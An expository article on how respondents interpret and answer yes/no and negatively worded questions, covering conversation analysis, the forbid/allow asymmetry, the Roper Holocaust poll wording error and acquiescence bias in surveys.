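The choice of affirmative word may be another clue. In an experiment with liquor merchants, "yes" made up 70% of the affirmative answers when they were asked whether a bottle cost more than a certain price. For ordinary requests such as "Could you tell me the price", it made up only 20 to 25%, and merchants mostly said "yeah" or "sure". Clark thinks people keep the more formal word for questions they take seriously. If so, "Yeah, sure" should mean "go ahead" and a plain "Yes" should be more worrying. But four of the six willing merchants in the closing-time experiment used the word "yes", so the passenger shouldn't rely on this.

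### How people grant and refuse

Timing is probably a better guide. *Preference Organization* (Pillet-Shore, 2017), a review of conversation analysts' research on recordings of everyday talk, reports that people usually grant a request promptly and plainly. When they refuse, they tend to delay, soften the refusal and give a reason, more often that they can't than that they don't want to. People respond to invitations in the same way. In one recording, Ann turns down coffee with a friend. She begins with a breath and a laugh, calls the offer sweet, says she doesn't think she can make it, and explains that she is running an ad in the paper and has to stay near the phone.

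Analysts call the plain form "preferred" and the hesitant one "dispreferred". These terms describe how people conventionally speak, not what they privately want or whether they prefer to say "yes".

If people answer "Do you mind" in the same way, a quick "Yes" or "No" with nothing after it probably gives permission, because someone who objected would have hesitated and explained. The two words then mean the same thing, as they seem to have done on the Stanford campus. An objection would sound more like "Well... yes, actually, I've got a bit of a cold." Pillet-Shore notes that people can depart from the pattern, but that a late acceptance can sound reluctant and an abrupt refusal rude. With "mind", a pause is also harder to interpret than usual, because the speaker may only be working out which word to use.

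Most of this evidence is missing in writing. Suppose a hotel's check-in form includes the question "Do you mind if we clean your room before noon?" with "yes" and "no" boxes. A guest who wants to sleep late ticks "yes", but a guest who is happy with the arrangement may tick it too. In conversation, the late sleeper would have apologized and given a reason, but the form has no space for either.

### "Mind", "any" and the expected "no"

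Like "any" and "ever", "mind" is used mostly in negative sentences and questions. "I don't mind the noise" is an ordinary remark, while "I mind the noise" sounds like a reply to someone who has just said the opposite. A listener who hears "Do you mind" can guess that the asker hopes for a "no".

One explanation for why the choice of term matters comes from *Preferring to Learn* (Tabatowski, 2022), which argues that someone who asks a yes/no question expresses a wish to learn that the proposition in it is true, if it is. Suppose an acquaintance at a party takes out a pack of cigarettes. He might naturally ask "Are you a smoker?" to invite you outside for one. "Are you a non-smoker?" has the same two possible answers, but he would be more likely to ask it if he wanted to smoke indoors and was worried about annoying you. On this view, a person who asks "Do you mind if I open the window?" is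 being considerate by wanting to hear any objection, and the question makes "no" the answer that lets everyone carry on.

When a doctor asks "Is there anything else?", a patient who gives the apparently expected "no" may leave with a problem unmentioned. In *Reducing Patients' Unmet Concerns in Primary Care*, Heritage, Robinson and colleagues (2007) tested whether replacing "anything" with "something" would help. They recruited 20 family physicians in Los Angeles County and a Pennsylvania town, and 224 patients who had come about an acute condition. Each doctor first saw four patients as usual. The researchers then randomly assigned the doctors to ask one of two questions once the patient had described the main problem: "Is there anything else you want to address in the visit today?" or the same sentence with "something else". Patients had listed their concerns before the visit, so the researchers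 could compare the lists with video recordings of the visits.

The "something else" question eliminated 78% of unmet concerns compared with the ordinary visits (odds ratio 0.154, p = 0.001). The "anything else" question had no statistically detectable effect (p = 0.122), and neither question made the visits longer. *Changing one word in a question from the doctor*, a summary by the US health agency that funded the trial, reports that among patients who had listed more than one concern, 90% said yes to "something else" but only 53% to "anything else". Heritage's explanation is that "any" subtly suggests that the doctor expects a "no".

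The wording changed how many patients said "yes", but not what they meant by it. The unreliable answer is "no". Nearly half of the patients with several concerns may have said "no" to "anything else", although some of them could already have mentioned everything on their list.

It is less clear why "any" would have this effect. Tabatowski, following earlier work, holds that "any" widens the range of things a question covers, so "anything else" would include even trivial complaints. That alone should make "yes" easier to say, since more things would count. If the trial's result is right, the apparent expectation of a "no" must have outweighed this.

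A later British study, which Heritage also worked on, found no such difference. In *Findings from a feasibility study to improve GP elicitation of patient concerns*, Leydon, Stuart and colleagues (2018) assigned 21 general practitioners to ask "Are there any other concerns that you'd like to discuss today?", to ask the same question with "some" instead of "any", or to consult as usual. Patients in the three groups discussed very similar numbers of concerns.

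The British result doesn't refute the American one. Leydon and colleagues designed their study to find out whether a full trial was feasible, and they report only descriptive statistics. There was also little room for improvement, since only nine of the 252 patients with complete questionnaires left without raising everything they had planned to. In half of the recordings without either question, patients brought up a particular issue or a list without being asked. "Are there some other concerns" might also have had a weaker effect because it is less natural than "Is there something else". Still, the case for a large effect of "any" rests mainly on one trial with 20 doctors, and the size of the effect may depend on how readily patients speak up anyway.

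## Do opinions change when a survey question is worded negatively?

In 1941, the American researcher Donald Rugg published a short test of question wording. He divided a sample at random into two halves and asked each half one question:

- "Do you think the United States should allow public speeches against democracy?"
- "Do you think the United States should forbid public speeches against democracy?"

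*Forbid Or Allow?*, Frankovic's column for CBS News, reports that 75% of the first half of respondents would not allow such speeches, but only 54% of the second half would forbid them.

"Forbid" is only an implicit negative, so the choice between the polarity and agreement mappings makes no difference here. A "no" to the first question means that the United States should not allow the speeches, and a "yes" to the second means that it should forbid them. In practice these are the same policy, because a government that does not allow a speech forbids it. Respondents were assigned a question at random, so the two halves should have held much the same opinions. Yet 75% answered "no" to the first question and 54% answered "yes" to the second, and these figures cannot both be the share of the public who wanted a ban.

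If these percentages cover only the people who said "yes" or "no", then 25% said "yes" to "allow" and 46% said "no" to "forbid". This fits the 21-point gap between those two answers that *Positive, negative, and bipolar questions* (Kamoen, Holleman and van den Bergh, 2013) reports. The two shares of "no", 75% and 46%, add up to 121%. So if everyone had answered both questions and the percentages had stayed the same, at least 21% would have said "no" to both allowing the speeches and forbidding them. Survey researchers call this pattern the forbid/allow asymmetry.

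Macmillan's *It Depends How You Ask*, a textbook illustration of the test, quotes Rugg's explanation that "forbid" "makes the implied threat to civil liberties more apparent". On this view, hearing "forbid" reminds someone that she values free speech, and for the moment she actually becomes more tolerant than she would have been after hearing "allow".

### Later tests of "forbid" and "allow"

Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser repeated the comparison in the 1970s and also found that people were more willing to say "not allow" than "forbid". They also tested the two verbs on other subjects, including the showing of X-rated films. Frankovic reports three more comparisons from 1989, one from New Zealand and two from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults.

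| Subject | Answers to "allow" | Answers to "forbid" |
|---|---|---|
| Speeches against democracy (Rugg) | 75% would not allow | 54% would forbid |
| Speeches promoting racism (New Zealand) | 13% would allow | 31% would not forbid |
| Marriages between black and white people (US) | 32% would not allow | 19% would forbid |
| A speech by an admitted communist (US) | 35% would not allow | 34% would forbid |

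The gap is 18 points for racist speeches and 13 for mixed marriages, but it nearly disappears for the communist's speech, even though that subject is close to Rugg's. Other researchers have had equally mixed results. Holleman (1999), in *Wording Effects in Survey Research*, therefore combined the experiments in a meta-analysis and found that people are generally more likely to say "no" to "forbid" than "yes" to "allow". According to Kamoen and colleagues, the effect in her analysis was large on average but varied so much that some new experiments should find no gap, or even a gap in the opposite direction. A pollster therefore can't correct another survey's results by subtracting Rugg's 21 points.

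### One attitude, two thresholds

Rugg could have got both percentages from a public whose opinions did not depend on the question. Suppose that people's tolerance of speeches against democracy runs from 0 to 10. Those at 3 or below are hostile enough to say "yes" to "forbid", and those at 8 or above are favorable enough to say "yes" to "allow". Those in between say "no" to both. If 54% of the public are in the lowest group, 21% in the middle and 25% in the highest, the "forbid" question gets 54% "yes" and the "allow" question gets 75% "no", as in Rugg's test. Neither figure measures the share of the public who want a ban, because the people in the middle have no clear wish for one.

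Hippler and Schwarz (1986), in *Not forbidding isn't allowing*, proposed that the people in the middle are indifferent to the issue and won't endorse either forbidding something or allowing it. They supported this with four experiments on 1,008 German adults. Waterplas, Billiet and Loosveldt (1988), in *The Forbid-Not Allow Asymmetry*, reached the same conclusion from interviews with about 300 Flemish housewives.

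Later evidence on indifference is less clear. *Positive vs. Negative* (Holleman, Kamoen and colleagues, 2016) reviews work in which the asymmetry disappeared once researchers left out respondents who called themselves indifferent. But it also cites Krosnick and Schuman, who found larger wording effects among people with more intense attitudes, and an analysis by Holleman in which several measures of attitude strength did not predict the asymmetry. So people with real opinions probably contribute to the asymmetry too.

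In *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'* (2006), Bregje Holleman argues that respondents hold similar attitudes under both wordings but translate them differently into the available answers. Her own account does not depend on respondents being indifferent. Someone who rather dislikes these speeches may still answer "no" to forbidding them, because "yes, forbid" is a strong thing to say. The same person may also answer "no" to allowing them, because "yes, allow" seems too favorable. On this account, the two questions measure the attitude equally well, but "no" to one does not mean the same as "yes" to the other.

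As with "support" and "oppose", a pollster who records a "no" to "forbid" as support for allowing the speeches is making a mistake. This is less serious than the reversals that "Do you not agree?" can produce.

### How Holleman tested the account

To compare the two explanations, Holleman divided answering into two stages. In the first, the respondent understands the question, recalls what she knows and believes about the subject, and forms a judgment. In the second, which researchers call mapping, she fits that judgment to the available answers. (This "mapping" is a mental step, unlike the polarity and agreement mappings.) The wording affects the first stage under Rugg's explanation, but only the second under Holleman's.

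She first looked at correlations, in one experiment on environmental issues and another on ethnic groups. The method treats an answer as the sum of a baseline, the respondent's attitude and chance error. If T is the attitude, and researchers reverse the "forbid" answers so that a higher score always means more tolerance, the two kinds of answer are:

allow = a₁ + b₁T + e₁

forbid = a₂ + b₂T + e₂

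The a terms are the baselines, the b terms measure how strongly each answer depends on the attitude, and the e terms are the errors. If both equations contain the same T, the questions are "congeneric". Answers to two such questions should correlate perfectly once researchers correct for the errors, even if a₂ is larger than a₁, which makes everyone look more tolerant on the "forbid" question.

According to the summary in *Agree or Disagree?* (Kamoen, Holleman and colleagues, 2011), after the correction, "forbid" questions correlated with "allow" questions as highly as identical "forbid" questions or identical "allow" questions correlated with each other. Holleman concluded that both verbs measure the same attitude, and that the difference in the answers must come from how respondents map that attitude onto the answer options.

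This is good evidence that "forbid" does not make people consult a different attitude, such as their view of civil liberties instead of their view of the speeches. But it does not rule out every change of attitude. If hearing "forbid" made everyone more tolerant by the same amount, the respondents would stay in the same order and the correlations would not change. In the equations, adding a constant to T has the same effect as raising the baseline.

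Chessa and Holleman showed respondents each question before its possible answers and timed both steps. People took equally long to read "forbid" and "allow" questions, but they took longer to choose an answer after "forbid". Because the delay came after they had read the question, this fits the mapping account, which holds that wording affects how people translate their opinions into answers. However, Kamoen and colleagues point out that the procedure was artificial because it prevented respondents from looking back at the question while choosing, which people filling in a survey often do.

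### Good and bad, personal and impersonal

"Forbid" sounds unusually harsh, so the asymmetry might be specific to that verb. Kamoen and colleagues (2013) tested this with thirteen pairs of Dutch adjectives in twelve experiments, with 1,619 participants in total. In each experiment, people read a text, such as a leaflet about organ donation or an epilepsy foundation's magazine, and rated it on a five- or seven-point scale. One version of the survey asked how far they agreed that the text was, for example, "personal", and another asked the same about "impersonal". All but one of the experiments also had a third version, with a scale running from "impersonal" to "personal".

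For five of the thirteen pairs, people judged the text more favorably when the question used the negative adjective. The table gives the average ratings, with those for the negative questions reversed so that a higher score is always more favorable.

| Pair | Positive question | Negative question |
|---|---|---|
| Personal / impersonal | 3.31 | 3.90 |
| Inviting / reluctant | 3.49 | 4.28 |
| Appealing / distant | 3.68 | 4.15 |
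| Simple / complicated | 4.59 | 5.26 |
| Expert / amateur (of the sender) | 4.07 | 4.61 |

People rate a text as more personal when the survey asks how impersonal it is. The gap for this pair is 0.59 points, but Kamoen and colleagues estimate that in 80% of similar experiments it would lie between −0.45 and 1.63. For the other eight pairs, including "fascinating" and "boring", the difference between the positive and negative questions was in the same direction but too small or too variable to generalize.

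"Forbid" may be an extreme case, but nothing here suggests that it is unique. Holleman and colleagues attribute the general pattern to a negativity bias. Negative words tend to be stronger than their positive counterparts, so people find them harder to endorse.

Some older studies found the opposite pattern. In one, people were more likely to agree that advertising results in "better products for the public" than to disagree that it results in "poorer products". In another, for seven of twelve statements, people were more likely to agree with the positive wording than to disagree with the same statement containing "not". A habit of agreeing (acquiescence) could explain such results. It shifts answers in the opposite direction from a reluctance to endorse negative words, so a survey affected by both may show no gap.

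### Where the extra reading time falls

If people find it harder to translate an attitude into an answer after a negative question, the difficulty should be visible in their eye movements. In *Agree or Disagree?*, Kamoen and colleagues gave 56 people, nearly all of them university students, a survey on Dutch smoking policies and tracked the eye movements of half of them. The questions used many pairs of opposites, as in "I think it is a good/bad idea to increase taxes on cigarettes". The answers were far enough from the question that participants could not read both at once, and the type of answer scale kept changing. So until participants looked at the answers, they could only read the question and think about the subject.

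Participants took about two seconds to read a question the first time. Negative questions didn't take longer, but participants went back to them more often. The table shows the results for the four groups of questions that the researchers analyzed. Answers are percentages for yes/no questions and averages for the others, and higher figures are more favorable.

| Subject and type of answer | Answers: positive wording | Answers: negative wording | Question reread: positive wording | Question reread: negative wording |
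|---|---|---|---|---|
| New smoking policies (yes/no) | 78% | 82% | 39% | 52% |
| Other measures against smoking (yes/no) | 61% | 73% | 41% | 66% |
| Role of politics (five-point) | 3.69 | 3.89 | 51% | 53% |
| Protecting vulnerable people from smoke (five-point) | 2.91 | 2.88 | 44% | 54% |

The results for the yes/no questions fit Holleman's account well. Participants read both wordings equally quickly, but with the negative one they more often had to reread before they could answer. The results for the five-point questions fit less well. In the questions on the role of politics, the wording affected the answers but had no measurable effect on rereading, while in those on protecting vulnerable people it affected rereading but not the answers. Difficulty in choosing an answer and a shift in the answers evidently do not always go together.

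The 2011 researchers also warned that timing the whole question could hide a small delay on a single word. A second eye-tracking study, *Why are negative questions difficult to answer?* (Kamoen, Holleman and colleagues, 2017), found that people took slightly longer to read a word such as "bad" than "good" the first time they read it. The large differences came later, when people reread negative questions more often and for longer, especially if they went on to answer "no".

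Kamoen and colleagues explain this last finding by what "no" means after a negative question. Answering "no" to "This book is bad" conveys something weaker than "This book is good". They suggest that this weaker meaning takes effort to work out, but also makes "no" a comfortable answer because it commits the respondent to little.

The explanation is plausible, but the eye movements alone don't establish it, because the researchers could assign the wording people read but not the answer they gave. People with lukewarm opinions may both hesitate longer and avoid calling a book bad, so their indecision could explain the extra rereading. The delay on the negative word is still evidence that people notice it, so overlooking it is probably not the main cause of the asymmetry.

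### The Utrecht experiment

Most of these studies used implicit negatives. The largest experiment that also tested "not" took place in the Dutch city of Utrecht in the weeks before the March 2014 municipal elections. It used a voting advice application, a website where people respond to political statements and learn which party agrees with them most. The site received 41,505 visits during those weeks.

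The researchers wrote positive and negative versions of 16 of the site's 30 statements. Ten of the negative versions contained an explicit negative, as in "The municipality cannot cut down on social work". The other six contained an implicit one, such as "banned" instead of "allowed" in a statement about heavily polluting cars in the city center. The site randomly assigned visitors to its standard version or one of four experimental versions, each of which mixed positive and negative wordings. The researchers excluded the standard group, visitors under 18, and those who had rushed or given the same answer throughout, leaving 31,112 users to compare.

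In *I Don't Know*, Kamoen, Van de Pol and colleagues (2018) examined how often these users chose "no opinion". People often choose it when they find a question hard to understand, and the site ignores these answers when calculating its advice. Since negative sentences take more effort to process, the researchers expected more "no opinion" answers to the negative versions.

| Statements | "No opinion", positive version | "No opinion", negative version |
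|---|---|---|
| All 16 | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| 10 with an explicit negative | 5.8% | 6.1% |
| 6 with an implicit negative | 4.6% | 4.1% |

When all negative wordings were grouped together, they made no difference to how often people had no opinion, because two small effects cancelled out. "Not" made people slightly more likely to have no opinion, as expected, while words like "banned" made them slightly less likely. Both effects were statistically reliable in such a large sample.

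One possible reason is that "forbid" has a clearer meaning than "allow". Forbidding something means putting up a barrier, whereas allowing it may mean removing a barrier or not putting one up. But Kamoen and colleagues acknowledge that people may instead find it easier to have an opinion about a change. In all six pairs with an implicit negative, the negative version proposed a change, such as banning circuses with animals when the city currently permitted them. In the ten pairs with "not", the negative version described the existing situation. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the two differences always occurred together.

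Holleman and colleagues analyzed the opinions that the same users did express, on a five-point scale from complete disagreement to complete agreement. They again reversed the answers to negative statements so that a higher score always meant a more favorable view. The average rose from 3.03 to 3.08 with an implicit negative and from 2.98 to 3.00 with an explicit one. Both shifts are tiny, though in the same direction as the forbid/allow asymmetry. The five-point scale may partly explain their small size, since earlier studies found smaller gaps with such scales than with "yes" and "no". Visitors to a voting advice site are also likely to be more interested in politics than most people.

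The shifts were larger among users with less education and less interest in politics. For the implicit negatives, the effect size (Cohen's d, which here compares the shift with the variation between statements) was 0.39 in the least politically sophisticated group and 0.06 in the most sophisticated. With "not", only the least sophisticated group showed a notable effect, at about 0.2.

The averages for "not" don't show that almost everyone understood it, because an overall average so close to the midpoint of the scale can stay nearly the same even if many answers are reversed. The midpoint is 3, so if every user had answered the ten negative statements the wrong way round, an average of 2.98 would have become 3.02. Such a mass reversal is very unlikely, and it would show up in the individual statements, where opinions were often well away from the midpoint.

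### When "no" agrees with the statement

Kamoen and colleagues' report on the "no opinion" answers also discusses a more serious problem with explicit negatives, using an example from a Dutch handbook by Dijkstra and Smit. An interviewer asks, "Do you think the government should not allow any more asylum seekers?" A man who wants the government to stop admitting them may well reply, "No, asylum seekers should not be allowed." His meaning would be clear in ordinary conversation. But in the survey, "yes" means agreeing with the negative statement, so an interviewer who ticks "no" records him as disagreeing, along with people who want more asylum seekers admitted.

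The man is using the polarity mapping, but the survey scores his answer by the agreement mapping, so it records the opposite of what he means. His opinion has not changed, and he noticed the "not", which he repeats in his reply. He differs from the people in the middle of Rugg's public, whose "no" is only weaker than the pollster supposes.

If the interviewer asked "Should the government forbid any more asylum seekers?", the same man would say "yes" whichever way he answers negative questions. The forbid/allow asymmetry might make him hesitate to endorse so strong a word, but it would not reverse his answer. This kind of error can arise with "not allow" but not with "forbid", even though both describe the same policy.

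The Utrecht experiment doesn't show how often the error occurs, because its users chose between degrees of agreement instead of "yes" and "no". "Disagree" refers explicitly to the statement on the screen, so it should cause less confusion, although Kamoen and colleagues think both kinds of answer are hard to interpret after "not". A user who opposes cuts to social work must still work out that this means agreeing that the municipality cannot make them.

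### From a percentage to a person

Rugg's experiment randomly assigned people to one of two wordings, so it is reasonable to attribute the difference in the distribution of answers to the wording. But each person heard only one question, so nobody knows how any of them would have answered the other.

The percentages do not even settle how many people would have said "no" to both. That figure is 21% only if nobody would have said "yes" to both. Every person who would say "yes" twice requires another who would say "no" twice:

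share saying "no" to both = 21% + share saying "yes" to both

Suppose that 10% of the public say "yes" to whatever an interviewer asks. Rugg would still have found 75% saying "no" to "allow" and 54% saying "yes" to "forbid" if another 31% would say "no" to both questions. In that case, nearly one in five of the people who said "yes" to "forbid" would have said "yes" to "allow" if they had been asked that question instead. The gap between the two halves of the sample therefore can't show whether a person who says "yes" to "forbid" firmly opposes such speeches or habitually says "yes".

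## How do surveys detect misread questions and habitual agreement?

In November 1992, the Roper Organization, an American polling company, began surveying adults and high school students about the Holocaust for the American Jewish Committee. One question asked whether it seemed possible or impossible to them "that the Nazi extermination of the Jews never happened". Of the 992 adults, 22% said "possible" and 12% said they didn't know. The Committee released the results in April 1993, and the Los Angeles Times (1993) reported that one in three Americans was open to the possibility that the Holocaust never occurred, a figure that evidently includes the people who didn't know.

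A respondent could affirm that the Holocaust happened only by saying it was impossible that it never happened. Someone who missed the "never" would have thought the question asked whether the extermination seemed possible, and would naturally have answered "possible". Roper would have counted her as a doubter. Her mistake resembles Anna's on the clinic's form, though the sentence is harder. The polarity and agreement mappings don't contribute to this mistake, because the answers offered were "possible" and "impossible" instead of "yes" and "no".

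JTA's *Pollster Disavows Results of Ajcommittee Holocaust Survey* (1994), a news agency report, describes how Burns Roper, the company's retired chairman, explained the mistake to a conference of pollsters. His company had rewritten a question submitted by the Committee, taking care not to encourage a "yes", and nobody noticed the double negative. The widespread doubt in the results seemed plausible afterwards because it was consistent with the answers to the other 16 questions, which showed a lot of ignorance. For instance, 38% of the adults either didn't know what "the Holocaust" meant or explained it incorrectly.

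### How pollsters traced the result to the wording

In January 1994, the polling company Gallup briefly explained the Holocaust to people, then asked half of them Roper's question and the other half, "Do you doubt that the Holocaust actually happened, or not?" In the second group, 9% expressed doubt and 4% were unsure, according to an Associated Press report in the Roanoke Times (1994). With Roper's wording, 33% said "possible", JTA reports. When Gallup asked a more specific question, fewer than 3% said that the Holocaust "definitely" or "probably" did not happen.

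Roper's company then repeated its whole survey in March 1994 with 991 adults, changing only the faulty question. The new version asked people whether it seemed possible that the extermination never happened, or whether they felt certain that it did. The table compares the adults' answers, as reported in JTA's *New Ajcommittee Poll Shows 1.1 Percent Deny Holocaust; Refutes Earlier Survey* (1994).

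| Answer | Original question | Reworded question |
|---|---|---|
| Possible that it never happened | 22% | 1.1% |
| Not sure | 12% | 8% |
| Impossible that it never happened (original) / certain that it happened (reworded) | 65% | 91% |

The second survey alone would be weak evidence about wording, because more than a year had passed. The museum had opened, "Schindler's List" had been in cinemas, and people's general knowledge of the Holocaust had improved. But a change in public knowledge can't explain the difference in results, because Gallup asked both of its questions in the same month, and Roper's wording still produced a high figure just two months before the repeat survey.

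The experiments do not show that the whole 21-point difference came from people who lost track of "never". Roper's rewording also replaced "impossible" with "feel certain", and a person who is certain about a historical event might still hesitate to call the alternative impossible. Gallup's 9% is much higher than Roper's 1.1%, perhaps because "doubt" is an implicit negative and causes some confusion too. The original question also did not have the same effect everywhere. The Committee's director, David Harris, said the Committee had found only 5% to 8% open to denial in the United Kingdom, France and Germany, which had made the wording seem more credible.

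The Christian Science Monitor's *Setting the Record Straight On a Holocaust-Denial Poll* blames the Committee for much of the delay in correcting the figure. Roper had told the Committee about the error soon after the release, but 14 months passed before a proper public acknowledgment. Harris defended the wait, saying the Committee first needed to test whether the wording had confused people.

A Gallup poll about foreign ownership at American seaports found a large wording effect. The polling blog Mystery Pollster reports that 38% of one group favored a bill to "prevent any foreign-owned company from owning cargo operations", while 68% of another favored a bill to "allow only U.S. companies" to own them. In both versions, "favor" means keeping foreign companies out, so a general habit of saying "favor" would raise both figures and can't explain the 30-point gap. David Moore of Gallup suggested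 that some people noticed the words "foreign-owned company" but missed "prevent", and said "oppose" because they opposed the companies.

### Why people say "yes" out of habit

Roper's company avoided encouraging an affirmative answer to guard against acquiescence, the habit of agreeing whatever the question. Hill and Roberts, in *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions* (2023), list three explanations from earlier research. Agreeing may be a personality trait, a response to a status difference between respondent and researcher, or a rule of thumb for people who don't know the answer. Conrad, Davis and colleagues, in *Probing in Cognitive Interviews Can Promote Acquiescence* (2025), add that people may think it polite to agree, or may want to avoid thinking about the question without letting it show.

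These explanations are hard to separate. People with less education acquiesce more often, which could mean either that they find more questions difficult or that they feel a greater difference in status. Hill and Roberts provide some support for the rule of thumb. They found more acquiescence in China than in the United States, and suggest this was because many of their questions concerned American politics, which Chinese respondents knew less about.

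Acquiescence also affects people's answers when they are asked whether they misread a question. Conrad and colleagues tested this while trying out a questionnaire on Latino health. After each question, interviewers asked 41 people whether they had understood it in a particular way, which the researchers had deliberately made unlikely. For example, after a question about whether people should be judged by their own actions and not by those of their families, the interviewer asked, "did you think primarily about the judgments of strangers?" Another 26 people instead described how they had understood each question.

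On average, the first group accepted 45% of the unlikely interpretations, alone or together with another. The second group volunteered them only about 23% of the time. In the first group, people without a bachelor's degree accepted 53%, compared with 31% for people with one. Education made little difference in the second group. So if a researcher asks "Did you miss the 'not'?", people who saw it may still say "yes".

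Some people who take online polls aren't trying to answer truthfully at all. Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* describes a December 2023 poll in which 20% of American adults under 30 agreed that "The Holocaust is a myth". When the center put the same statement to a panel it had recruited by random sampling of home addresses, only 3% of adults under 30 agreed, so a double negative can't explain the difference. The center thinks the original poll included many people who rushed through it for a reward. To find such people in an earlier experiment, it asked members of an online sample whether they had a license to operate a nuclear submarine, and 12% of those under 30 said yes.

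Researchers can also look for acquiescence by comparing an "agree" question with one that has no agreeing answer. YouGov, a British polling company, did this in questions about the government's help for Ukraine. When it asked people whether they agreed that the government was "not doing enough", 22% did, and 24% did when the question added "or disagree". When people instead chose between "too little", "too much" and "about the right amount", only 17% chose "too little". YouGov attributes the difference to acquiescence, but the last version also added a middle answer, which may have attracted people who would otherwise have agreed only mildly.

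### How much belief in conspiracies is agreement?

Acquiescence matters most when few people hold a belief. If 30% of respondents say "true" to a rumor, some may believe it and others may have no idea and choose "true" by default. Hill and Roberts reviewed 28 studies that measured belief in false or conspiratorial statements and found that 27 used questions with answers such as "true" or "agree".

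To measure acquiescence, or habitual agreement, researchers asked 53 questions across six surveys in the United States and China. Each question had two versions with opposite meanings, and each respondent was randomly given one. For example, some people judged the statement "Pope Francis endorsed Donald Trump", and others judged "Pope Francis DID NOT endorse Donald Trump". Calling the second statement false means the same as calling the first one true, so without acquiescence, the share of people who do each should be about equal.

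For 52 of the 53 questions, more people endorsed the original claim when they could do so by agreeing. The table gives three of the American results.

| Claim | Agreed with the claim | Disagreed with its opposite |
|---|---|---|
| The FBI director told Congress about new Clinton emails in October 2016 | 64% | 22% |
| Trump refused in a debate to say whether he would concede if he lost | 53% | 32% |
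| Regular people sometimes need to be a little violent to make sure votes are counted correctly | 24% | 12% |

The largest gap among the rumors and conspiracies was 43 points in the Chinese sample, for the claim that Barack Obama was born abroad. Only one question, about whether the US government planned the September 11 attacks, had a gap in the other direction, of 12.5 points. Hill and Roberts suspect they worded the opposite version of that question badly.

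Some of the other pairs may not have been exact opposites either, but this probably doesn't explain the effect. To check, Hill and Roberts looked separately at 35 pairs that differed only by a "not" and minor changes of tense. The average effect was slightly larger for these (8.9) than for the more doubtful pairs (7.3). Paying people for correct answers to questions about political facts didn't remove the effect either. This is evidence that laziness isn't the whole explanation, though money can't help someone who doesn't know the answer.

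Acquiescence can also make a belief seem more common in one group than another. In the 1950s, researchers believed that less educated Americans were more authoritarian, based on surveys that measured authoritarianism with statements an authoritarian would agree with. *The American Voter* (1960) showed that less educated people only seemed more authoritarian because they agreed more often with statements in general.

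Hill and Roberts found a similar distortion in research on fake news. They scored belief in a headline from 0 to 1, with "don't know" as 0.5. For widely reported fake stories, average belief was 0.15 higher when a story suited the respondent's political side, but the difference was only 0.083 when the wording was reversed. People at both political extremes acquiesced more than those in the middle, and everyone acquiesced more on claims that suited their side. For half of the questions Hill and Roberts used from three earlier studies, being very conservative had a statistically significant relationship with belief under one wording but not the other.

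### How to separate an opinion from a habit

Acquiescence pushes the two versions of a question in opposite directions, which makes it possible to estimate and remove. Let q₁ be the share of people who assert a proposition by agreeing with it, and q₂ the share who assert the same proposition by disagreeing with its opposite. Suppose that the real share is T, and that acquiescence adds d to the first figure and subtracts d from the second:

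q₁ = T + d

q₂ = T − d

Adding the equations removes d, and subtracting them removes T:

T = (q₁ + q₂)/2

d = (q₁ − q₂)/2

The mean of the two figures therefore estimates the opinion, and half the difference estimates how much the tendency to choose "agree" shifts each figure. For the question about violence, q₁ is 24% and q₂ is 12%. The estimated share who think violence is sometimes necessary is (24 + 12)/2 = 18%, and the estimated shift is (24 − 12)/2 = 6 points. Using both versions equally often is called balanced keying. Hill and Roberts apply the same principle to correlations by giving the two versions equal weight in the analysis.

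The calculation assumes that acquiescence is equally strong in both versions. Hill and Roberts call this assumption untested and recommend that researchers also publish the results for each version separately.

The assumption may not hold for rare beliefs. Suppose that 12% of people agree with every statement and the other 88% answer sincerely. The habitual agreers contribute 12 points to q₁ and none to q₂, so the sincere group contributes the other 12 points of q₁ and all 12 points of q₂. About 14% of the sincere group (12/88) therefore hold the belief. The formula gives 18% because it counts half of the habitual agreers as believers, which is too many if their beliefs resemble everyone else's. It would be accurate in this example only if opinion were evenly split.

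### When people misread the reversed question

Balanced keying also requires a reversed question, and some people answer reversed questions incorrectly. Survey researchers call these questions reversed items and often include them in a longer list of statements. *To Mix or Not to Mix Positively and Negatively Worded Items* (2024), published by IEA, an association that runs international studies of education, reviews research on people who give similar answers to items with opposite meanings. Studies have flagged between 1% and 36% of respondents for this, depending on the sample and the method.

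Suppose a student agrees both that her school is safe and that it is not safe. She may agree with every statement out of habit, or she may think the school is safe and have misread the second statement. Her two answers aren't enough to tell which. Other students disagree with both statements. Habitual agreement can't explain this, but misreading can, since a student who thinks the school is unsafe will disagree with both if she overlooks the "not".

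A few careless respondents can mislead researchers about what a questionnaire measures. In *Factors Defined by Negatively Keyed Items*, Schmitt and Stults used simulated data to study factor analysis, a technique that groups items whose answers tend to vary together. When 10% of the simulated respondents ignored whether an item was positive or negative, the negative items formed their own group. A researcher might wrongly conclude that these items measured a separate attitude.

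However, people can also misread items when they are being careful. Swain, Weathers and Niedrich (2008), in *Assessing three sources of misresponse to reversed likert items*, varied the wording of items and recorded wrong answers and response times. Neither inattention nor acquiescence could explain the results, which fitted the idea that people make more mistakes when they need more mental steps to compare an item with what they believe. To reject "My school is not safe", for example, a student has to compare "safe" with her opinion, take account of the "not", and then choose "disagree". Printing "NOT" in capitals, as Hill and Roberts did, should help people who skim, but it may not help a student who reads every word and still makes a mistake in these steps.

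The effect of misreading on the balanced-keying calculation depends on what most people think. In the table below, nobody agrees out of habit and everyone understands the original question, but one person in ten misreads the reversed question and gives the opposite of the answer they intend.

| Real share, and q₁ | q₂ | Estimated opinion | Estimated pull of "agree" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 74% | 77% | +3 points |
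| 20% | 26% | 23% | −3 points |

Misreading looks like acquiescence for the majority view but like a habit of disagreeing for the minority view, where it would partly hide any acquiescence. Hill and Roberts may therefore have underestimated acquiescence for conspiracies that few people believe. Despite these problems, Weijters and Baumgartner, in *Misresponse to reversed and negated items in surveys*, recommend reversed items because they help control acquiescence, but advise using them with caution.

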